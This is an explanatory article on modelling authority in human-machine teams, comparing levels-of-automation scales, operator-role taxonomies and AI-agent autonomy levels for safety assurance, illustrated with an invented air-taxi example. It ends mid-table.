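# Modelling who holds authority in human-machine teams, and assuring that the arrangement is safe

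## What authority and assurance mean in a human-machine team

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. A flight crew and the automation on its flight deck can form one, as can a driver and a car that steers itself on the motorway. When mistakes in the work can kill people, somebody has to assign authority, which means deciding which member of the team may take which decision. Somebody also has to show that the assignment is safe. This is part of assurance, the branch of engineering that supports claims about a system with argument and evidence.

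For a long time, the assignment of authority hardly needed writing down, because a person commanded and the machine executed. Aviation is one field where this is changing. In the NASA memorandum *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025) expect increasingly autonomous systems to make teams in which people and machines hold non-traditional roles more common. They say the effects of these new allocations still need research.

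### Authority, responsibility, ability and control

Authority is the right to decide on a function or to carry it out. A designer or a procedure assigns this right. A function is a job the system must do, such as holding a course or closing a valve, and an agent is any human or machine team member that can decide or act. Several agents may hold authority over the same function at once. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome of a function, whether or not one carries it out.

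Ability is having the skill and resources, including time, to perceive the situation, choose a suitable action and perform it. Control is actual influence over events. An agent with control acts to make the situation develop as intended, and normally monitors the result and makes corrections.

In everyday work one person often has control, ability, authority and responsibility, which makes them easy to confuse. On a hypothetical ship in a narrow channel, the autopilot is steering, so it has control. A local pilot on the bridge knows where the shoals are and how to avoid them, so she has the ability. The ship's standing orders allow only the captain to change course or disengage the autopilot, so he has the authority. A manager ashore has the responsibility, because he answers to the regulator if the ship runs aground. If the autopilot holds a course towards a shoal, the pilot is the only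 person who recognises the danger, but she isn't allowed to correct the course, and the manager who will answer for the grounding is not aboard.

Authority also has two layers, the right to perform a function and the right to change who performs it. For example, a car's designers might let the driver switch the automation on and off, but let the automation only propose doing so.

A common design rule is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Breaking the first half produces an authority-responsibility mismatch, where one agent may do the job and another answers for it. The second half is harder to follow than it looks. Engineers on HAVEit, a European project on highly automated vehicles, deliberately broke it because the law of the time required that drivers could always override the automation. Their automation could take over in an emergency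 that left the driver too little time to react, but the driver kept the right to take control back.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a person should always have final authority. Advocates of human-centred automation usually claim that a person should. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that it depends on the context, since human capabilities are limited and authority is connected with responsibility.

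Machines can hold authority and exercise control, but responsibility stays with people and organisations. According to *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), legal authorities presume that humans are ultimately responsible for what an automated system does. The paper therefore requires teams to be designed so that an inquiry can trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. It describes the limits of a machine's authority using the term "authorised power", which means the range of actions that a team member may take without referring to a superior. Anything outside that range is forbidden. The definition assumes that every member has a superior, which is true of many teams but not all.

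### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Function allocation is the assignment of a system's functions to its human and machine agents. Discussions of it nearly always start with eleven statements from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The list became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The version below paraphrases the original, which De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

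| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
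| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Read literally, the list gives a procedure for dividing work into functions and allocating each one to people or machines, whichever do it better. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful, writing of "present-day machines" and warning that nobody could foresee what machines people might build later. Several entries in the left-hand column are now out of date. They also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills affect the choice.

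Critics have objected to the procedure more than to the facts. It assigns each function permanently, though often either a person or a computer could do the job acceptably and the better choice changes with circumstances. It also gives no way to assign functions that both do well or that neither does well. The most radical objection, which de Winter and Dodou trace through the work of Sidney Dekker and David Woods, is that handing a function to a machine changes the work that remains and so creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. On this view, designers should ask how people and machines can coordinate instead of who does what.

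De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory, to be judged by whether it captures the main regularity simply. For them, that regularity is that functions get automated when machines outperform people at them. They argue that more detailed models tend to cover only narrow applications, and that many have been tested only in the laboratory. They also argue that theories of coordination offer designers no explicit way to decide whether to automate a given function. This last argument is strong, because someone does have to decide. Researchers also still find the list worth testing. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, did so in an experiment on a physical task that a human and a robot share.

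The defence leaves a gap that is important for authority, because the list compares only abilities. A machine's faster reactions do not determine whether a person may stop it, or who is accountable when it reacts wrongly. The 1951 report went beyond its list by proposing equipment that would make it impossible for anyone, in the air or on the ground, to break basic safety rules, such as by clearing two aircraft into the same airspace. This would give a machine a veto over a human controller, and comparing their skills is not enough to decide whether it should have one.

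### Tools and team members

Engineers have conventionally treated machines as tools. An autopilot that holds the altitude a pilot has set is a tool in this sense, because it carries out the pilot's decision and the pilot keeps authority over the altitude. A machine that is allowed to break off a landing on its own judgment has some authority of its own, even if much of the hardware is the same.

Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, describe a machine teammate as one that works with people fluidly and interdependently towards a shared goal, and that appears able to act independently, adapt and learn. It needs some freedom to make decisions without others, and it must be able to scan and analyse its surroundings, choose in line with its assigned goal and learn from the results. They say current systems have less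 autonomy than this, so "team member" partly describes what designers are working towards. We can use the term for this working relationship without deciding whether the machine is a colleague in any deeper sense.

Functions are hard to allocate one by one because they depend on each other. If a machine flies and a person watches, the person's job depends on what the machine displays and how much warning it gives. Neogi and colleagues point out that the 1951 report, famous for claiming that people are poor monitors, claimed only that they are poor *passive* monitors. Some apparent human weaknesses may therefore come from tasks and displays that fit badly with how people think, which designers can change. Whether a person can use their authority to intervene depends on these tasks and displays. A pilot who is allowed to take over at any moment may be unable to do so after forty minutes with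 nothing to do.

### Hazard analysis and the assurance case

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could reach a state that leads to harm. In one common form, analysts go through the system's functions, suppose that each fails or misbehaves, and work out the consequences. In aviation, they must also record how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. When analysts write "the pilot disconnects the faulty unit", they are assuming that the pilot has the authority to disconnect it and the ability to notice the failure in time and respond correctly. Neogi and colleagues warn that the pilot may lack the time or the skill, in which case the analysts cannot count on the pilot to contain the failure.

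An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when its subject is safety. The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), quotes the official British definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to disasters including a factory explosion in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which were followed by recommendations that safety be argued explicitly. Safety cases are now widespread in industries from rail and nuclear power to medicine and defence.

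Under ISO/IEC 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases, a case has a top-level claim, an argument that runs through subordinate claims, evidence, and explicit assumptions. The standard sets requirements for the presence and structure of these parts but not their quality, so a case can conform and still be weak. The final draft of a companion volume, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), keeps claims, argument and evidence central.

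Suppose a railway wants to argue that the barrier at a level crossing is down whenever a train passes. The argument might rest on two claims, that the equipment detects every approaching train and that the barrier then drops in time, with test records as evidence for both. It also rests on the assumption that nobody raises the barrier by hand while a train is near. If the only written rule is that a signaller "supervises" the crossing, no one can tell whether that assumption holds. The signaller might be allowed to raise the barrier at any time, only after the train has cleared, or only when a car is trapped on the line. Each of these rules has its own hazards and needs its own argument.

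The hazard analysis and the assurance case therefore both need an exact statement of who may do what, and when. Neogi and colleagues argue that nobody can start assessing an aircraft's safety without knowing its functions, which depend on whether and how parts of the aircraft will team with a human.

No statement of authority can be exact about every situation, though, because nobody can list every emergency. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55 per cent of them, and in over 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or defined procedure covered the malfunction. A usable statement of authority therefore has to specify who may improvise when no procedure applies.

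### An invented air taxi

Consider as an example a small electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and carries passengers across a city. The aircraft, its operator and its crew are invented, but NASA-funded research has included similar elements. Neogi and colleagues describe one project in which an automated co-pilot learned when to alert the pilot to position errors during landing and when to disable a sensor that seemed faulty. In another, remote operators handle delivery drones beyond their line of sight.

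The air taxi has a team of three. An onboard pilot sits at the controls. An automated co-pilot, which is software, reads all the sensors and can fly the aircraft. A ground operator watches several flights from a control room and can send commands over a radio link. Each member can contribute to all three of the team's shared functions: choosing the landing site, flying the approach, and switching off a faulty position sensor.

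| Function | Onboard pilot | Automated co-pilot | Ground operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the landing site | Sees the weather and any obstacles on the pad | Calculates which sites the battery can reach | Knows which pads are free |
| Fly the approach | Can fly it by hand | Can fly it from start to finish | Can order the aircraft to hold or break off, with a delay |
| Switch off a faulty position sensor | Can compare the display with the view outside | Compares the sensors continuously and can disconnect one | Sees the same readings, later, beside those of other aircraft |

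Every cell in the table describes an ability. A Fitts-style comparison could pick the best performer in each row, and would probably assign the sensor to the co-pilot. Suppose two position sensors disagree by ten metres, thirty seconds before touchdown. The co-pilot is about to switch off the one it has classed as faulty. The pilot, looking at the pad, believes that sensor is the correct one. The ground operator has just assigned the aircraft a different pad. All three are competent, but the table does not show whose decision stands. We also need to know, for each of the three functions, who decides, who can overrule that decision, and who answers for the result.

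## How levels-of-automation scales represent authority

Engineers often describe who decides by giving a level of automation, which is a rank on a scale of how much of a task the machine does or decides. Three of the best-known scales come from research on how people work with machines. Another comes from SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, and a fifth comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). All five go from little automation to a great deal, but they rate different things, and a higher level doesn't always mean that the machine has more authority.

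### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The oldest of the five comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviews how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. It lists ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. The table paraphrases the later wording in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

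| Level | What the computer does | What the human may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follow the recommendation or not, and act |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human objects within a limited time | Veto |
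| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Learn what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Ask what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Learn what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

Authority stays with the human through the first four levels. The computer's influence grows, because by level 3 it is discarding options that the human may never see, but the human still makes the choice and carries it out. At level 5 the computer gains the right to carry out the action, but it needs the human's consent, so the human keeps the right to decide.

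The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the human objects. Level 7 removes the veto, and from there on the levels differ mainly in what the human finds out. The scale therefore combines rankings of help (levels 1 to 4), authority (4 to 7) and information (7 to 10). Information is still relevant to authority, because a person who doesn't know what the computer did can't correct it.

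When the air taxi's two position sensors disagree, a co-pilot at level 5 asks the pilot for permission to switch off the one it suspects. If the pilot is watching the pad and doesn't answer, the sensor stays on and the aircraft continues with two conflicting positions. At level 6, the co-pilot switches the sensor off if the pilot doesn't answer, even if the pilot correctly believes it is the good one. Which level is safer depends on whether it is worse to keep a faulty sensor on or to switch off a good one, and on how often the co-pilot is right.

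How much authority a veto gives the pilot also depends on how long the pilot has to object, because a two-second veto may be impossible to use. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, warns that people sometimes need much longer than designers expect to diagnose a failure and regain manual control. He also asks how long automation should wait for a person before it takes control. "Level 6" does not specify the waiting time, so a designer has to state it separately.

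The number of levels also varies. In 2014 Sheridan printed a version with nine, omitting the one where the computer decides whether to inform the human. Level 9 in that version, where the computer ignores the human, is level 10 in the older list, so anyone who writes "level 9" in a safety document has to say which list they mean.

A levels-of-automation scale doesn't specify who may change the level. Sheridan separates adaptive automation, which changes how it works when some measured quantity such as altitude or traffic density changes, from adaptable automation, which a person has to reset. He wrote in 2014 that nearly all automation in aviation was adaptable. Two aircraft could both be at level 6 even though the pilot sets the level in one and the software sets it in the other.

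### Four stages and 10,000 profiles

A single level of automation has to describe a whole task, even though a machine may do one part of it almost alone and have no authority over another. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by splitting each function into four stages of information processing and rating each stage separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. They offered this scheme as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

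For the faulty sensor, the stages would look like this:

- Information acquisition is reading the sensors.
- Information analysis is comparing the readings and working out which sensor is wrong.
- Decision selection is choosing whether to switch one off.
- Action implementation is switching it off.

If each stage can take any of ten levels, independently of the others, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible profiles, compared with ten levels on the original scale. Fixing the decision stage at level 5 still leaves 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 profiles, so two systems that both need a person's approval before acting can differ greatly in the other three stages.

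The figure of 10,000 is an upper limit. Each stage is described as a continuum that need not have ten steps, and the 1978 levels fit the decision stage much better than the others. It's hard to say, for example, what a veto over reading a sensor would be. Many of the profiles would also be pointless, such as one where a computer makes every decision but a person has to type in every reading.

Authority over the aircraft lies mostly in the last two stages, decision and action. Suppose one automated co-pilot has levels 10, 10, 4 and 1. It gathers and analyses all the information and recommends one action, which the pilot carries out. Another has levels 3, 3, 7 and 7, so it does less of the sensing and analysis but acts and then informs the pilot. The first has a higher average level (6.25 against 5) but much less authority. Totals and averages are therefore misleading measures of authority,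 and a designer can judge it better from the decision and action levels alone.

All the extra detail concerns one human and one machine. Rating the air taxi's three functions this way gives 10,000³ (one trillion) possible profiles, but none specifies whether "the human" is the pilot or the ground operator.

### Endsley and Kaber's scale

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) presents a scale for dynamic control tasks, where the situation keeps changing while the operator works. Researchers had begun to discuss intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved and aware of the situation, and Endsley and Kaber tested a set of these levels with 30 people. Their scale also has ten levels, each of which assigns four jobs to the human, the computer or both.

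| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Carries out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
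| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The order of the levels roughly follows the computer's share of the work, but it is not a ranking of authority. In the "Selects" column, the human selects alone up to level 5, shares the choice at level 6, and selects alone again at level 7. At level 6 the computer may pick an option and carry it out if the human consents, and the human may substitute another option. At level 7 the human regains the sole right to select, but can choose only from the computer's list. The "Carries out" column also goes backwards once, between levels 3 and 4.

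In the table, levels 9 and 10 differ only in the monitoring column. But the human who monitors under supervisory control (level 9) may also intervene, which the human can't do under full automation (level 10). The right to intervene is separate from the four jobs, so a table of who does each job can easily leave it out.

### The SAE driving levels

The levels that car makers and lawmakers refer to come from SAE International's J3016, first issued in 2014. The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), was still current in March 2026. The levels depend on who performs the driving task (steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it) and who performs the "fallback", which is taking over when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions its maker designed it for.

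- At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency.
- At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed.
- At Level 2 it does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- At Level 3 it does all the driving under limited conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- At Level 4 it also performs the fallback itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder.
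- At Level 5 it does all this wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive.

An SAE level applies to the driving feature that is switched on, not to the car. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle with a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 parking feature. The role of the person in the driver's seat changes each time they switch features.

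SAE International calls its numbered levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". They name categories, and Level 4 isn't meant to be better or more sophisticated than Level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far more capable technology. An accurate description of a feature therefore gives both its level and its operating conditions.

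The scale includes a transfer of authority that its summary definitions don't mention. At Levels 1 to 3, the system must disengage immediately when the person asks. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, which gives it a temporary right to refuse. For example, a car driving itself at high speed in a tightly spaced convoy may first leave the convoy, because a person might not be able to drive safely with such small gaps. The scale permits this delay but doesn't require it, so two Level 4 features can differ on this point. Some Level 4 vehicles have no driver controls, and the most a passenger can do is demand a stop.

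The level also describes what the manufacturer intends rather than what happens on the road. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still has the role of standby driver. A prototype intended for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even while a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. The test driver's authority over the car can't be inferred from the label "Level 4". SAE International avoids the word "control" partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" could wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority.

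J3016 covers people outside the vehicle, including a remote driver who may overrule the system, but each level describes the relationship between one driving system and one user in one role.

### EASA's AI levels

EASA's levels apply to AI applications in aviation, in the air and on the ground. In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) bases them on the relationship between an AI-based system and its human end user:

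- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information automatically, with no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions.
- Level 1 systems help people to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with people, and take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

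Of the five scales, EASA's comes closest to a ranking of authority. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog's account of EASA's latest draft, the sub-levels depend on whether a person deals directly with the AI, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has been given. At Levels 0 and 1, people make every decision. At Level 2, the AI has partial authority and a human can override it at any moment. At Level 3, the AI has full authority.

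Level 3 has two forms in this account. At 3A, a remote person can step in when the system alerts them, and at 3B no human is involved. A Level 2 user may intervene because of something they have noticed themselves, whereas the 3A overseer relies on the machine to detect that it needs help. If the air taxi's co-pilot assigns high confidence to the wrong sensor, nothing will prompt it to send an alert. The draft also includes "delegated oversight", where a second, independent system takes over monitoring the first. The safety argument would then have to cover the authority of both machines.

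None of this is binding yet. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2, and its foreword says the paper is not "definitive or detailed guidance". A proposed third issue, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. In a separate formal rulemaking process, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (NPA 2025-07, 10 November 2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists only the first proposal.

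### Using the scales

A level on one scale doesn't translate directly into a level on another, because the units and the rankings differ.

| Scale | Unit rated | Team assumed | What the order follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheridan and Verplank | A task or decision | One human, one computer | Help, then authority, then information |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | One stage of a function | One human, one automated system | The machine's share of that stage |
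| Endsley and Kaber | A control task | One operator, one computer | Roughly, the computer's share of the work |
| SAE International | The driving feature in use | One user, one driving system | Officially nothing; in practice, the driving duties left to the person |
| EASA | An AI application | One end user, one AI-based system | Mostly authority |

The step from SAE Level 4 to Level 5 reflects capability, since it changes where the system can drive but not who may overrule it. None of the five scales ranks human effort. A machine can take over most of a task and still leave the person with the tiring job of watching it.

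The co-pilot in the earlier example, which switches off a sensor unless the pilot objects in time, is at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. EASA's Level 2 seems the closest match, provided that the pilot can also override the action afterwards. Endsley and Kaber's scale has no level for a timed veto, and the SAE levels don't apply to aircraft.

Within one scale, though, a level is a useful abbreviation. The purposes SAE International lists for its driving automation scale, J3016, include clarifying the driver's role, settling which systems a law or standard covers, and saving time in communication. On the document's tenth anniversary, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credited it with giving the field common terms, first for the technology and later for the human roles. When Sheridan wrote in 2014 that decision tools at levels 2 to 5 were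 appearing at air traffic controllers' workstations, a reader with the list of levels could tell that none of the tools would act without a controller's approval.

The scales also help with an early, coarse design choice. Sheridan points out that whether to keep people "in the loop" isn't a yes-or-no question, and a list of levels shows the intermediate options to a designer who might otherwise consider only manual and automatic. For the air taxi's sensor, the team could rule out levels 1 to 4 if the pilot has no hand free to throw the switch, and levels 7 to 10 if a wrong disconnection would be catastrophic. In a few minutes, they would have narrowed the options to consent or a timed veto.

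Regulators can use levels to decide how much evidence to ask for. In slides from November 2025, EASA tags its objectives with labels such as L1+ and L2+, apparently to show the lowest level at which each applies. A developer whose system moves from recommending to acting would then have more to demonstrate. EASA also wants the effort to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system, and says a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

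People can rely heavily on a system that has no authority to act, which is a reason to be careful with levels here. If busy pilots accept every recommendation from a Level 1 system that only recommends actions, without checking, its errors reach the aircraft just as surely as if it had authority to act. SAE International attaches no requirements to its own levels and warns against calling a feature unsafe because it fails to meet the definition of Level 4.

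No level on any of the five scales specifies who answers for the outcome. David Kaber himself later listed this omission among the criticisms of such scales, EE World reported. EASA treats it as a separate matter and suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

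## How operator-role taxonomies represent authority

An operator role is a named position, such as supervisor or approver, that defines what a person may and must do in relation to a machine. Operator roles can distinguish the air taxi's pilot from its ground operator, which levels of automation can't do because they refer only to "the human".

One role name usually covers several rights and duties. If the air taxi's ground operator has the title "supervisor", most people would assume that she has a duty to watch the flights and notice when something goes wrong, the right to order an aircraft to break off a landing, and responsibility for the outcome. Another company might give the same title to someone who watches and reports but may not give orders. To find out how much authority a role carries, we have to identify its rights separately.

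### Scholtz's five roles

Scholtz's *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (2003) describes an early set of five roles and the information each requires. At the time, most users of mobile robots steered them remotely through a video feed, and robotics experts had designed most of the controls for other experts. Scholtz wanted to work out what people would need once robots did more by themselves and their users knew less about robotics.

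| Role | What the person does | What the person needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | Oversees the whole situation, often with several robots, and sets the goals | The plan, overall progress, and which robots are departing from the plan |
| Operator | Adjusts a robot's behaviour when it is unacceptable, or steers it remotely | The robot's plans, its picture of its surroundings, and the state of its sensors |
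| Mechanic | Repairs or adjusts the hardware | What failed, and whether the repair corrected the robot's behaviour |
| Teammate | Works alongside the robot and gives it commands within the supervisor's goals | The robot's current state and what it can do now |
| Bystander | Shares a space with the robot without working with it | What the robot will do next, and what makes it react |

The supervisor has authority over the goals, the operator over the robot's behaviour, and the mechanic over its hardware. Three people can therefore hold authority over one robot without conflict, provided that their decisions are separate.

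The air taxi's ground operator is closest to Scholtz's supervisor role, despite her job title, because she watches several flights and can assign a different landing pad. The pilot is an operator while correcting the automated co-pilot or flying by hand, and a teammate while the two divide the work. The pilot may switch between these roles several times during one approach.

In Scholtz's scheme, a human "teammate" has more authority than the robot, although the word suggests equals. Scholtz expects people and robots to contribute according to their abilities, but leaves final control with the user. The human teammate may command the robot, but not the other way round. When the air taxi's position sensors disagree, a pilot who is the co-pilot's teammate in this sense makes the final decision, even if the co-pilot is right.

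The bystander can influence the robot without having any authority over it. For example, somebody who steps in front of a delivery robot may make it stop. A hazard analysis still has to include bystanders because their actions affect what the robot does.

### In, on and out of the loop

A shorter and more widely used scheme describes people as in, on or out of "the loop". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces a version from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. With a human in the loop, the system suggests an action and proceeds only if the human approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless the human stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without human involvement. A fourth category, "human support", covers systems that only make recommendations. The OECD's version roughly condenses Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, with "in the loop"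 at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "in the loop" and "on the loop" more exactly. A person is in the loop of a decision process if it cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. They argue that the ten-level scale obscures this difference in kind by presenting the move from consent to a timed veto as one more step.

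The definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" suggest that a person is in the loop if the process stops when they do nothing, and at most on the loop if it continues. Someone whose signature is mandatory is therefore in the loop, even if they sign everything without reading it.

"On the loop" still covers very different amounts of authority, depending on when the person can intervene. Baum and Laux distinguish people who watch in real time, people who review the system's work periodically, and people who set limits in advance and revise them later. Only people watching in real time can change a decision as it is being made. A ground operator who reads the air taxi's logs every evening could change the co-pilot's settings for later flights, but not correct a landing that had already happened.

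One person can also have several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its user's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the user overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. The user is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. A statement that "the human is in the loop" therefore has to specify which decision it covers as well as which person.

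These definitions describe what a person can cause, which may differ from what they are allowed to do. A passenger who could prevent the co-pilot's next decision by pulling out a power cable would meet the definition of being on the loop, even without any right to intervene. Baum and Laux recognise that effective oversight requires information, ability and authority as well as a position in the causal chain.

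Other writers use the same terms differently. In *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), "in the loop" means giving real-time feedback to guide or correct a system, which Baum and Laux would often class as being on the loop. The paper associates "on the loop" with supervising low-risk systems, so its use of the term partly describes risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation the human prevents harm, in autonomous weapons they authorise important actions, and in machine learning they provide feedback that developers can use for training. A requirement for "a human in the loop" could mean any of these roles.

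Sources also disagree about which position gives better protection. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) regarded "in the loop" as the current default, and many expected to move people onto the loop as confidence in the systems grew. One exception was a participant from defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions. By contrast, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux in treating oversight as something people do from on the loop, and holds that routine approval of every output provides no oversight.

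Both positions are reasonable, because one is about the right to decide and the other is about how people use that right. A pilot who must approve every sensor disconnection has more authority than one who can only object. But an assurance case shouldn't count the approval as a check if the pilot always presses "yes" without looking.

### Feng and colleagues' roles for users of AI agents

AI agents are software systems that use AI models to carry out tasks, often in many steps and with tools such as a web browser. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. To show how the levels differ, they imagine a user asking an agent for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The request and the agent's model, tools and computer are the same at every level.

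- At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does much of it. The agent suggests searches or summarises reports, and acts only when the user invokes it or approves.
- At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. Both of them plan and divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
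- At level 4 the user is an *approver*. The agent makes contact only when it can't continue, for example because it needs a password, or when an important action needs approval.
- At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The agent has the same abilities in all five versions, which differ only in how its designers have arranged the work between it and the user. This supports Feng and colleagues' main claim, that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. This is the same distinction as that between authority and ability.

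The proposed test for assigning a level partly loses this distinction. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and class it as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise they increase user involvement step by step until it succeeds, and the involvement it needed determines its level. An agent that can finish every task alone would be classed as level 5, even if its designers required it to ask permission before every action. The test measures how much help an agent needs, so it would have to be combined with a check of what the agent may do without permission.

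The role names don't reliably indicate the user's rights. A user who moves from collaborator to consultant can lose the right to take over, even though "consultant" sounds senior. In this scheme the user is the consultant and the machine leads, but in an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent compare with this one, the human leads and the AI is a consultant that acts only when asked.

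An approver's authority depends on which actions the agent brings for approval. Users can list these actions in advance, but for anything they haven't listed, the agent has to judge what is important enough to ask about. Feng and colleagues leave open how it could do this reliably. If the air taxi's co-pilot had to ask the pilot before taking "consequential" actions but classed switching off a sensor as routine, the pilot would not get the chance to refuse that action.

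The observer's off-switch is a crude veto, because it stops everything and doesn't let the user choose an alternative. Stopping a research agent may only waste some time, but stopping an automated co-pilot thirty seconds before touchdown is safe only if somebody else can fly the aircraft. The schemes also differ in how they would classify a level 5 agent. It makes every decision itself, which resembles the OECD's "out of the loop", but a user who can stop it in time is on the loop by Baum and Laux's definition.

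Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A user's approval therefore doesn't guarantee that a person has approved.

Approval is a demanding job for a person. Mitchell and colleagues say that to do it well, the approver must judge each decision as an expert would, foresee unintended results, and keep track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. The approver is usually also trying to finish their own work. Repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues criticise formal descriptions of user roles for omitting these demands. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research, but the omission is clear in the five levels, which list the controls a user must have and not the time or knowledge needed to use them.

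### Schemes that divide roles into parts

Two papers from 2026 break authority into parts. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) propose a metamodel, a model of what other models may contain. It represents both people and AI agents as "actors" and gives each actor a level based on four kinds of authority.

| Level | Carry out a task | Divide it into subtasks | Start new tasks | Change how the team works | Human's part in decisions |
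| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL0, passive tool | No | No | No | No | Always decides |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No | Must confirm |
| AL2, delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on context |
| AL3, proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Approves critical decisions |
| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversees |

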